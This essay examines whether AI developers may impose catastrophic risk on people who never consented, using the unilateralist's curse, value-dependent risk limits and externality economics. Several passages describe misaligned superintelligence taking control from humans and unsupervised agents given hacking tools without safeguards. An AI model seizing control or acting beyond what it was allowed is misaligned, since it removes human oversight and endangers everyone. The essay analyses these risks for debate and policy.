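# Catastrophic AI risk imposed without consent, and the differing values of AI developers

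## The argument and the people it concerns

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a comparable irreversible disaster. OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost any intellectual task, and some of their researchers think the attempt could kill everyone. Their main worry is alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. A superintelligent system with different goals might take control away from people, and nobody has a reliable way to prevent that yet. The companies continue partly because they hope for great benefits, for instance in medicine, and partly because they expect rivals to continue without them.

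Developers disagree about how much danger those hopes can justify, and some of the disagreement is reasonable. One person may care most about curing the diseases of people now alive, another about generations not yet born. A critic can accept that both sets of values are decent, and even that a developer has weighed everything with care, and still object that nobody gave the developer permission to run the risk on everyone else's behalf. The objection goes in five steps:

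1. Building advanced AI carries a non-trivial risk of catastrophe.
2. The risk falls on everyone.
3. Almost nobody who bears the risk has agreed to bear it.
4. Holding a reasonable set of values does not by itself give anyone the authority to endanger others.
5. So a developer who goes ahead needs some further justification.

The first three premises are factual, and evidence could overturn any of them. The fourth is moral. The fifth statement is the conclusion, and strictly it also needs the moral assumption, rarely stated, that putting others in serious danger without their agreement requires justification. Hardly anyone would dispute this if the chance of death were one in ten, but it is less obvious when the probability is very small, since every driver imposes a little risk on every pedestrian without asking.

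The factual premises also depend on some moral judgement. "Non-trivial" needs a threshold, and "agreed" needs a definition (does a voter agree to whatever an elected government permits?). The conclusion is weaker than it may look. It implies that a developer who says "we thought hard about it and our values are sound" has not yet answered the objection, but it does not imply that the developer must stop.

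### Who decides and who bears the risk

A third party is anyone exposed to a developer's risk who takes no part in the decision to create it. That covers nearly all of the world's eight billion people, including paying customers, since subscribing to a chatbot gives them no say in what the company trains next. Executives and board members are not third parties, and the researchers who do the work arguably aren't either. These people would die in an extinction too, but most of the harm would fall on third parties. Economists call that part an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it.

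Value disagreement is disagreement about what matters and how much, and it can remain even when people agree on all the facts. Legitimacy is the standing to make a decision that binds or endangers others, which is different from the ability to make it well. A neighbour might invest a family's savings better than the family does and still have no right to invest them. Under Premise 4, good values may likewise help an AI developer decide well, but they do not settle whether the decision was the developer's to make.

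In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) illustrates the argument with a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that has begun to lift and asks the family in the back seat whether to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, at a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family says no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release GPT-5. Häggström admits that the two cases differ. In the AI case, nobody knows the probability of disaster, and the possible gains and losses are both vastly greater. Unlike the driver, Altman had sought permission from few or none of the people whose lives might be at risk.

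Häggström thinks all three differences oblige Altman to show more restraint than the driver. That seems right for the lack of permission. It is less clear for the stakes, because a useful AI model offers much more than five minutes saved, and a larger benefit counts in favour of going ahead. The taxi example illustrates premise 3 better than it shows how the risks and benefits compare.

Häggström finds one precedent for a choice to risk everything on the planet. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and judged it very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and experimental evidence was lacking. The project tested the bomb anyway. It was secret, so the public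 had no chance to agree or object. The modern case is harder to defend because many people who build AI think the danger is large, whereas the physicists thought theirs was remote.

How large does a risk have to be before premise 1 holds? Zero is the wrong standard. Häggström points out that anyone who crosses a street has some minute chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and that a probability of 10⁻³⁰ is not worth a raised eyebrow. One in a million is already different. Multiplied by eight billion lives, it comes to 8,000 expected deaths:

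8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 8,000

Häggström does not treat this calculation as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms. People also differ widely in how much risk they consider acceptable. But the calculation shows that the argument can start from probabilities far lower than those that developers' staff give.

### What developers' own staff say

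On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote on X, accusing both of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that, in Coxon's view, staff at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation, while staff at Anthropic understood it well but believed that no rival would act as responsibly as they would, and so felt bound to get there first.

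*Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reproduces another post in the thread, in which Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon added that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately".

Coxon's standing as a witness is mixed. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had spent only four months of those three years at Anthropic, and that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He was concerned about what pressure would do later. He also left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

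The replies from people who stayed matter more. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Hubinger also stressed that the risk from current models was low. He was worried about systems that might come out of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, which then does the same.

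Samuel Marks, who leads another oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within the next few years. Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." According to Marks, developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing less responsible competitors. Marks wrote that existing methods can nudge a model towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align it, and that the plan, as far as there is one, is to make AI systems that can align their successors better than people can align today's models. Marks works on safety at Anthropic in the hope of lowering the danger, and wrote that many staff at AI developers desperately want to slow down.

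These statements are directly relevant to premise 1 and make it hard for either company to claim ignorance, but they are still beliefs. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that Hubinger gave a personal estimate, and a subjective probability for an unprecedented event is not a measurement. Marks's remark about seniority is one insider's impression. Some readers suspected marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

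But Hubinger's figure is not unusual. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* presented it alongside estimates from three of the best-known people in the field, and Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts.

| Who | Chance | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |
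| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | 10–20% | AI causing human extinction |
| Elon Musk | up to 20% | AI catastrophe |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | things going "really, really badly" |
| Typical machine learning researcher, 2022 | 5% | extinction or a similarly severe outcome |
| Typical machine learning researcher, 2022 | 10% | the same, through loss of control of AI |

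The rows measure different things. Hubinger's estimate has a deadline, while Hinton's, as Axios gives it, has none. Amodei's 25% includes bad outcomes well short of extinction, so it can't be read as the table's highest estimate of extinction. The survey's figure for disaster through losing control of AI is higher than its figure for AI disaster by any route, which is logically impossible. Evidently the answers depended on the wording of the question. The survey is still useful because people who worry about AI are more likely than others to take a safety job at Anthropic, and most machine learning researchers in 2022 had no such job. Premise 1 requires only that the true figure not be negligible, and few people who hold these estimates could call it that.

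Premise 4 also has support from inside the industry. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design the character of its model Claude. In a public explanation, he put the probability that technology of this kind destroys humanity's future in double digits. He wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on every living person, and that he supported efforts to ensure none ever could. Ideally, he wrote, no single government or multinational project would be able to either, though he was less sure this was feasible once anyone builds superintelligence at all.

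Carlsmith took the job even though he did not think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence currently justified the danger. The only kind of justification he thought might work was an appeal to what other developers would do anyway. He thought a wiser and better coordinated world would forbid every such company, including Anthropic, to proceed, but he did not conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone. Someone can therefore accept the whole argument and still work for a developer, provided they believe that the further justification in step 5 exists.

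Coxon and Amodei disagreed on much the same point. On 13 September Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But Coxon had written that the final stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", meaning its internal chat system, and that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei ruled out halting the training of models. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the technology blogger paddo (2026) interprets the essay as leaving Anthropic to set its own pace while outside evaluators watched. In paddo's view, the two men agreed about the danger but disagreed about who should be in control. Better risk estimates would not settle that disagreement, because it is about legitimacy.

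### Those who deny the first premise

The computer scientist Cal Newport answered Hubinger and Marks the day after Coxon resigned, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He starts by explaining how AI agents work. An ordinary computer program sends a large language model a description of a goal and the current situation, carries out the action the model suggests, and then repeats the process with an updated description. Millions of software developers use such agents to write code. Newport cites an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of records of this work, which found no high-severity incidents.

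Newport attributes the frightening cases to a narrow class of agents whose makers give them hacking tools, strip the safeguards from the underlying model, put few or no checks on what they execute, and leave them running unsupervised, sometimes for days. He thinks the companies could stop developing these agents tomorrow and lose almost no revenue. He also believes language models' abilities are too uneven and limited for agents built on them to become superintelligent on their own and threaten human existence.

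If Newport is right, premise 1 fails for extinction, and the argument as given above no longer works. But his denial rests on limits that have been moving quickly. Nolan reported that on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models and said that it had begun training a significantly more powerful one on 28 August. Newport's claim is also about language-model agents "on their own", whereas Hubinger fears successors that AI systems help to design. To answer Hubinger, a sceptic has to show that this process will stall, and listing what today's models do badly does not show that. However, The Next Web noted that plenty of serious researchers also put the risk far lower than Hubinger does, and some at effectively zero, because they do not think the field is on a path to the leap in capability that he describes.

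Although he is sceptical, Newport still calls the companies reckless because, by their own account, they are building something that could kill billions and that they cannot reliably control. He also expects unrestricted models with powerful tools to do serious harm even without superintelligence. His objection would therefore not apply to a narrower version of the argument about large but survivable disasters.

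The sceptics' doubts also do little to excuse the developers themselves. Axios asked its readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Boeing could not defend itself by citing an outside engineer who thought the aircraft sound if its own safety staff had heard that engineer out and remained unconvinced. Hubinger's position is similar. Someone who puts the risk at over 10% has presumably already allowed for the possibility that the sceptics are right. A developer who holds that estimate and goes ahead accepts a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, even if it later turns out that nobody was ever in danger.

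Outsiders can use the sceptics' view more freely. A legislator who finds Newport persuasive has less reason to restrict AI on grounds of extinction, whatever Anthropic's staff believe. A developer who sincerely thinks the risk negligible is also in a different position from Hubinger, because that developer rejects premise 1. But such a developer may be wrong, and third parties would be harmed by the mistake. Häggström would therefore put the burden on companies to show convincingly that a system's risk is small before they release it.

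## How developers with different values accept different risks

Two developers can make opposite choices about the same project because one of them has misjudged how likely or how bad an outcome is. This is an estimation error, and better evidence can in principle correct it. They can also choose differently because their values differ, and evidence about the project cannot resolve this value disagreement. Real disputes usually involve both. Newport and Hubinger disagree mainly about facts, but settling those facts would not settle how much risk a cure for ageing is worth. The difference is easiest to see by starting with a model in which everyone has the same values.

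### When only the estimates differ

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that a harmful action tends to go ahead when any one of several well-meaning agents can take it alone. They give the example of Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits from England in 1859. He thought they could do little harm and would provide some hunting. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

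In the model, each of N agents can start a project without the others. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each will start the project if its value for the common good seems positive. Nobody knows the true value, V*, so each agent relies on an estimate, V* + d, where d is a random error. The errors are independent, and each is as likely to make the estimate too low as too high.

Suppose the project is harmful, so that V* is below zero. An agent will wrongly go ahead if the error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero. Writing F(d) for the probability that an error is no larger than d, the chance that a given agent makes this mistake is

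p = 1 − F(−V*)

All N agents hold back with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If V* = −1 and agents' errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an agent wrongly starts the project only when its error exceeds +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent starts the project is 29% with two agents, about 50% with four, 58% with five and 82% with ten.

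The group in this model goes wrong even though no agent is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic estimate decides whether the project starts, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Excessive caution does far less damage. If V* were +1, the project would fail to start only if all five agents badly underestimated it, which would happen in about 1 in 10,000 cases.

The most obvious of the three remedies Bostrom and colleagues propose is sharing information. If the five agents average their estimates and act on the result, most of the errors cancel, and the chance of wrongly starting the project drops from 58% to about 1%. But agents may not know of each other, the information itself is sometimes dangerous, and rival companies have commercial reasons to keep their data private. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that people often still disagree after a full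 briefing and a long discussion.

Agents who cannot talk to each other can discount their own optimism, as experienced bidders do at auctions, where the winner is often the person who has overestimated the prize most. Before acting, an agent should ask what the project is likely to be worth given that everyone else who could have started it has declined. In one version of the model, projects are as likely to be good as bad, and an agent should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two agents, or 1 when there are four. For the project with V* = −1, using the threshold of 1 cuts the chance that any of the four agents wrongly starts it from 50% to about 9%. To set the threshold, however, each agent has to know how many others there are and how noisy their estimates are, which is usually unrealistic.

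The remaining remedy is to defer to the group, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Agents keep their own opinions but let a shared rule decide. Even an absurd rule helps, such as letting only the tallest of the five decide, which cuts the chance of a mistake to 16%, the same as for any one person. A majority vote lowers it to 3%. The paper does not settle whether people who could not start the project, but would live with its results, should also vote, and it notes that deference might have stopped Galileo. Laws and customs can do the same job without a vote, but deferring to national law recreates the problem between countries when the most permissive one can act for the world.

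Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that institutions already limit the unilateralist's curse in many fields. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch any dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three.

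### When the values differ

Suppose that several developers have shared everything they know and make no errors in judging a project. They all agree that it has a probability x of causing extinction, and they agree on what success would bring. They differ only in their acceptable-risk limit, meaning the highest probability of catastrophe at which a person or institution would still go ahead. Each developer proceeds if x is below its own limit, so at least one will proceed if x is below the highest limit in the group.

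The decision therefore falls to the most risk-tolerant developer, much as it fell to the most optimistic one before. By the same formula, if 16% of potential developers have limits above x, a random group of five will include at least one of them 58% of the time. But that developer has judged the danger correctly and thinks the prize is worth it, so it has made no mistake by its own standards.

Pooling information can no longer help, because the developers have already done it. Discounting one's own optimism does not help much either, because a developer who is keener than its rivals, and knows that different values explain this, has no reason to think it has misjudged the odds. People who believe that moral questions have right answers are an exception. They might treat the disagreement of thoughtful rivals as a sign that their own values are mistaken. Something like the original model would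 then apply again, with the error in the values instead of the odds, but technical data would not reveal that error.

A vote would still reduce the risk by moving the decision from the highest limit to the middle one. Developers who differ only in their estimates can accept the vote because they all want the same thing and voting gets them more of it. But when their values differ, a developer who loses the vote gives up a project that it correctly believes to be good by its own standards. It then needs a reason other than accuracy to accept the result, such as the others' right to a say.

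Differences in values also last longer than random errors. Errors vary from one project to the next, so a different developer may be the rash one each time, but a developer with an unusually high limit on acceptable risk will repeatedly be the first to go ahead.

### How values set the limit

A developer's limit depends on how it values three outcomes: extinction, holding back and success. Suppose extinction counts as zero, holding back is worth H and success is worth S. Going ahead beats holding back when (1 − x) × S is greater than H, which makes the limit

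limit = 1 − H/S

The highest acceptable risk of catastrophe is 50% if success is worth twice as much as holding back, but about 1% if success is worth only 1% more. The values of holding back (H) and success (S) depend on whose lives the developer counts and what it thinks makes those lives better, so the formula is not neutral.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts years of life for people who already exist. Their average remaining life expectancy is about 40 years, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. He assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that constant rate a person would live another 1,400 years or so on average. Building superintelligence then raises life expectancy if

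(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever x is below about 97%. If success raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The gap between the 97% and 33% limits comes from a factual forecast about medicine, but values can also change the limit substantially. Some people care less about a year of life the further off it is. Discounting the future at 3% a year makes 40 expected years worth about 18, and 1,400 worth about 33, so the limit falls from 97% to about 44%. The limit also depends on personal circumstances. If success added 20 years to every life, someone with 10 years left could accept a 67% risk on this reasoning, and someone with 60 years left could accept 25%. Bostrom therefore expects the old, the sick and the poor to gain more from an early launch than the young and comfortable.

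A developer with a high limit may still do better to wait. The formula compares launching now with never launching, but developers can also delay while safety research reduces the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a case in which research reduces the risk by 10% a year. If the future is not discounted, the best delay is about eight months for a starting risk of 20%, and a little over nine years for a starting risk of 50%. In both cases the launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 19%, which few people would consider safe.

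Bostrom, who compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, has warned against reading the 97% as an acceptable level of risk. Below that level, launching would raise life expectancy under his assumptions, but the figure leaves out much else that matters. Discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he wrote that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people, but that he thought the exercise worthwhile because concern for them may be one part of a more plausible view.

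That defence is reasonable but incomplete, because existing people want more than a long life. Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that many of them, including him, care about future generations. He guesses, without survey evidence, that an average person would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. In the online discussion, critics cited long-term planning for nuclear waste and the climate as evidence that people care about the distant future, and Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on the present population. Both observations can be true, since a person may care much less about future people than about living ones and still care whether any exist.

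### Counting future generations

Giving future people full weight can greatly change the limit on acceptable risk. Häggström cites a conservative estimate, also from Bostrom, that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. On that estimate, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, compared with 8,000 if only people now alive are counted.

By the same numbers, giving eight billion living people an extra 1,360 years each adds about 10¹³ years of life, while extinction would destroy about 7 × 10¹⁷ years if each future person would otherwise live to 73. A developer who counts all those years equally, and expects superintelligence to lengthen only the lives of people now alive, should therefore accept a risk of no more than about 0.0015%, or one in 67,000. Such a developer also has more reason to wait, because delay leaves the much larger future intact,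 even though some people die in the meantime. Bostrom notes that he had earlier found, on this view, that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

However, this calculation leaves out any benefits to future people. If superintelligence would lengthen their lives too, S grows along with H, and the limit can rise again. A developer who cares about the distant future is therefore not necessarily cautious, because the limit depends heavily on what they expect AI to do for people not yet born.

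### When more wealth is worth less

Besides longer lives, many developers expect AI to make everyone much richer, and people disagree about how much the extra wealth is worth. Another $10,000 a year would transform the life of someone who lives on $5,000, but a millionaire might barely notice it. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility and often describe its strength with a number, γ (gamma). The higher γ is, the faster the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

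In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal publication 2024), the economist Charles Jones shows how much the best policy depends on γ. In his first model, each further year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of extinction, a figure Jones says he made up. The best policy is to keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption (10% growth divided by 1% risk). That ratio is about six for an average American today, and it rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from further wealth.

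With γ = 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches ten, which takes 40 years and brings the total risk of extinction to 33%. With γ = 2, the best policy is to stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the annual risk is instead 2%, the ratio at which to stop is five. The ratio for Americans is already above five, so the best policy under either value of γ is never to start.

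In a second model, people face the risk of extinction only once, at the launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live to 100 on average. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for three values of γ.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings limitless consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
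| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, wealth cannot raise wellbeing past a certain ceiling, so even infinite consumption adds little to the limits in the lower two rows. Halving mortality adds much more, because extra years of life compensate directly for a risk of death.

Jones also tests the effect of giving more weight to the future. With limitless consumption and γ = 2, this lowers the limit from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves mortality unchanged. If AI halves mortality, giving more weight to the future raises the limit from 30% to 91%, since many more generations would enjoy the longer lives.

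These figures are better evidence of how sensitive the answer is than of what the right limit would be. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses the same kind of model, cautions that the model lets an individual's preferences about consumption over time determine how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Someone might be relaxed about their consumption over time but very cautious about extinction. Jones also acknowledges that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, so their limits would be lower than his.

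*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept more risk. A developer's high risk limit may therefore reflect selfishness rather than a reasonable moral view.

### Aaronson's Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023) as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02". By the formula above, a limit of 2% means that he thinks a future without those answers is worth 98% as much as one with them. Häggström later used the term more broadly, to mean the risk of extinction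 from AI that a person finds acceptable.

Some readers took the 2% for Aaronson's estimate of the danger, but he pointed out in his next post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, that he had never said so. His actual estimate of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction was also about 2%, but only by coincidence. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". New evidence about AI could change his estimate, but he could not decide from that evidence alone how much the answers are worth.

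### The same 10% estimate, opposite decisions

Two companies might both put the risk of extinction at 10%, about the level Hubinger gave, and agree that success would bring 10% growth without lengthening anyone's life. But their values might differ, with the first company's corresponding to γ of about 1 and the second's to γ = 2.

Both companies think that building advanced AI has a 90% chance of leading to a future in which AI succeeds. The first company values a future without advanced AI 65% as much as that one, so it builds, because 90% is more than 65%. The second company values a future without advanced AI 95% as much, so a 90% chance is too low and it stops. Neither could change the other's mind with better data about the risk, because they already agree on it.

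The two companies' values lead them to different decisions only because their shared risk estimate of 10% falls between their limits of 35% and 4.9%. If both thought the risk was 1%, both would build, and if both thought it was 40%, neither would. If they came to believe that AI would halve mortality, the second company's limit would rise from 4.9% to 29%, and it would build too. Research can therefore end some disputes between developers with different values if it moves the shared estimate or the limits far enough.

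Adding cautious companies would not change the outcome. If ten others shared the second company's values, the first would still build, and everyone would face the 10% risk.

### Risk that adds up over many releases

A risk limit must also specify whether it covers one release or several, because developers release one model after another. Häggström warns that a company willing to accept a 2% risk for GPT-5 would presumably accept it again for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and its rivals might do the same for their own models. If every release carries a 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ. After 35 releases, that chance is 49.3%, making extinction more likely than survival.

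The calculation assumes that every release carries the full 2% risk. A company willing to accept that much may release many models that carry far less, and Hubinger himself considers the risk from current models low. The calculation still gives good reason not to apply the same limit to each release without tracking the total. Aaronson would accept a 2% risk in exchange for answers to all of humanity's greatest questions, and a single new model would deliver only some of them. A developer with his values should therefore treat 2% as the limit on the total risk from all its releases. Spread evenly over 35 releases, that limit allows a risk of about 0.06% for each, or roughly one chance in 1,700.

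No company can keep to such a budget alone, because its rivals' releases endanger the same people. If one competitor accepts a 10% risk with each release, the chance of surviving seven of its releases is below 50%, however careful the other companies are.

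## Why an agreement among developers leaves out those who bear the risk

Because every company's releases endanger the same people, developers have good reason to agree on a common limit. Such an agreement can settle a dispute between developers with different values. But it does not close the gap between what a developer risks by a release and what everyone else risks. Economists have studied gaps of this kind for a century.

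### Costs that fall on other people

In *The Economics of Welfare* (first published in 1920), the economist Arthur Pigou distinguished two ways of counting what an investment yields. The private net product is what the investor receives. The social net product also includes the investment's effects on other people, with harms counted as negative. Industrialists generally consider only the private net product. This focus does no damage as long as the two products are equal.

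Private profit differs from benefit to society when someone who serves a paying customer also helps or harms other people, and nobody can charge those who benefit or make the business compensate those who suffer. *Pigovian tax*, an archived encyclopaedia article, gives Pigou's example of a contractor who builds a factory in a crowded neighbourhood. The neighbours lose light and health, and their streets become more congested. The contractor builds anyway if the factory is profitable, even when the neighbours lose more than the owner and the customers gain. Pigou concluded that government interference could make a country richer in such cases, and the corrective taxes named after him are one form of it.

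Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, include catastrophic risk among the possible externalities of AI, alongside more familiar ones such as higher electricity bills near data centres. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that the central policy problem of advanced AI is that developers create such risks but do not bear them.

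### How much of the loss a developer bears

Suppose a new release adds 0.1% to the chance of human extinction. If each of eight billion lives is worth $1 million, the expected loss is

0.001 × 8 × 10⁹ × $10⁶ = $8 trillion

A developer worth $2 trillion, roughly what Anthropic's listing could fetch, would lose all its value if humanity went extinct. At a 0.1% risk of extinction, its expected loss is $2 billion, and the expected loss to everyone is 4,000 times larger. The ratio is the same at any probability, because both losses are proportional to it. A safety measure that removed the 0.1% risk would be worth up to $8 trillion to humanity, but a company protecting only its own value would pay at most $2 billion for it.

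Developers would die too, but the risk to their own lives gives them little additional reason for care. Suppose 5,000 executives, directors and senior researchers share in the decision, and each values their own life at $10 million, ten times the figure used for everyone else. At a 0.1% risk of death, that adds $50 million to the developers' expected loss of $2 billion and lowers the ratio of everyone else's loss to theirs from 4,000 to about 3,900. For the two losses to be equal, each of the 5,000 would have to value their life at about $1.6 trillion. Fear of death would do little to deter a single executive either. Someone who values their life at $10 million would accept a 0.1% risk of dying for anything over $10,000, and a successful release could add far more than that to the value of their shares.

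The ratio describes a developer's financial incentive, not anybody's motives. Some staff at these companies clearly worry about people outside them, and a developer who gave strangers' lives full weight would count the whole $8 trillion, but the company has no financial reason to do so.

The prices can be challenged. US regulators commonly value a life at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, which would raise the ratio above 40,000. Economists derive such values from small risks. If people typically want $1,000 to accept an extra 0.1% chance of dying, economists value a life at $1 million, though hardly anyone would sell their life for that. Multiplying the value of one life by eight billion also leaves out future generations and anything especially bad about everyone dying at once. At $1 million per life, certain extinction would cost $8 quadrillion, about 70 times what the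 world produces in a year, so nobody could pay it as compensation.

The 4,000-to-1 ratio also applies only to extinction. In an example about damages, Weil assumes an AI catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm on average. That equals a million deaths valued at $1 million each, and is half the value of the company in the example above.

More seriously, the calculation counts only losses. On these assumptions, a 0.1% risk costs each person $1,000, so a release that brought everyone benefits worth more than that would pass a cost-benefit test. The 4,000-to-1 ratio therefore shows only that the developer's own potential loss is a very poor guide to whether the release is a bad idea. Weil accepts that AI may benefit outsiders, but points out that governments can subsidise those benefits directly, and that this is usually better than excusing developers from the risks.

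### When bargaining can solve the problem

Bargaining between the parties is a possible alternative to taxes and rules. The economist Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) questioned the conclusions that economists had drawn from Pigou, using the standard example of a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours. Suppose the smoke does $300 of damage to a laundry next door, and a filter costs $200. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the factory buys the filter, because that is cheaper than paying for the damage. If the factory has a right to emit smoke, the laundry buys the filter, because that is cheaper than bearing the damage. The filter is installed either way, and the law affects only who pays for it.

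The general claim, which later economists called the Coase theorem, is that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome, whoever holds the right at the start. An outcome is efficient if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem applies only if entitlements are clear, so that everyone knows who must pay whom, bargaining costs almost nothing, and everyone affected takes part. Coase stressed that real bargaining is often too expensive.

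Suppose an AI project carries the same 0.1% risk and, for simplicity, benefits only its developer. If every person has a right to refuse the risk, the developer must pay each of them at least $1,000. That comes to $8 trillion, four times what the company is worth, so it gives up the project. If the developer has a right to go ahead, people can pay it to stop. Buying the entire company for $2 trillion would cost them $250 each, less than the $1,000 loss they would avoid. The project stops in both cases, as the theorem predicts.

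Neither deal could happen in practice. The law has not settled whether a company may add 0.1% to everybody's chance of dying, so it is unclear who should pay. If people had a right to refuse, the developer would have to find and persuade all eight billion of them, and any one could hold out for more money. If the developer had a right to go ahead, each person would do best to let the others pay the $250, since the protection would also cover people who don't pay. And once the public had bought out one developer, a second could start a similar project and ask for the same payment.

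Developers can bargain with each other much more easily than with everyone who bears the risk, because there are only a few developers, they know each other, and their lawyers could meet to negotiate.

### A fair deal between three developers

Three hypothetical developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, are each worth $500 billion. Alder would accept at most a 1% risk of extinction, Birch 5% and Cedar 20%. Without an agreement, Cedar decides for all three because it tolerates the most risk, and it plans a launch with a 20% risk of extinction.

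This example counts only what each company stands to gain or lose. Raising the risk from 5% to 20% costs Alder and Birch an expected $75 billion each (15% of $500 billion). Suppose the riskier launch is worth $90 billion more to Cedar than a launch at 5%. If Alder and Birch each pay Cedar $55 billion, in cash or computing capacity, to launch at 5%, Cedar receives $110 billion for giving up $90 billion, and Alder and Birch each avoid an expected $75 billion loss, so all three end up $20 billion better off.

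They settle on 5%. The deal seems fair to them, since nobody lied or made threats and the gains are equal. It can also be efficient. Alder would gain another $20 billion from a limit of 1%, but if the lower limit would cost Birch and Cedar more than $20 billion, no further payment that Alder would be willing to make could persuade them.

Now suppose the public would accept a risk of only 0.01%.

| Highest risk accepted | Who accepts it | Expected deaths at that risk |
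|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | the public | 800,000 |
| 1% | Alder | 80 million |
| 5% | Birch, and the agreement | 400 million |
| 20% | Cedar | 1.6 billion |

The agreed limit of 5% is 500 times the 0.01% that the public would accept. Better negotiation among the three companies would not have helped, because any compromise would fall between 1% and 20%, and even 1% is 100 times too high for the public. At $1 million a life, lowering the limit from 5% to 0.01% would be worth about $400 trillion to the people excluded from the negotiation, compared with the $60 billion gain that the three companies divided.

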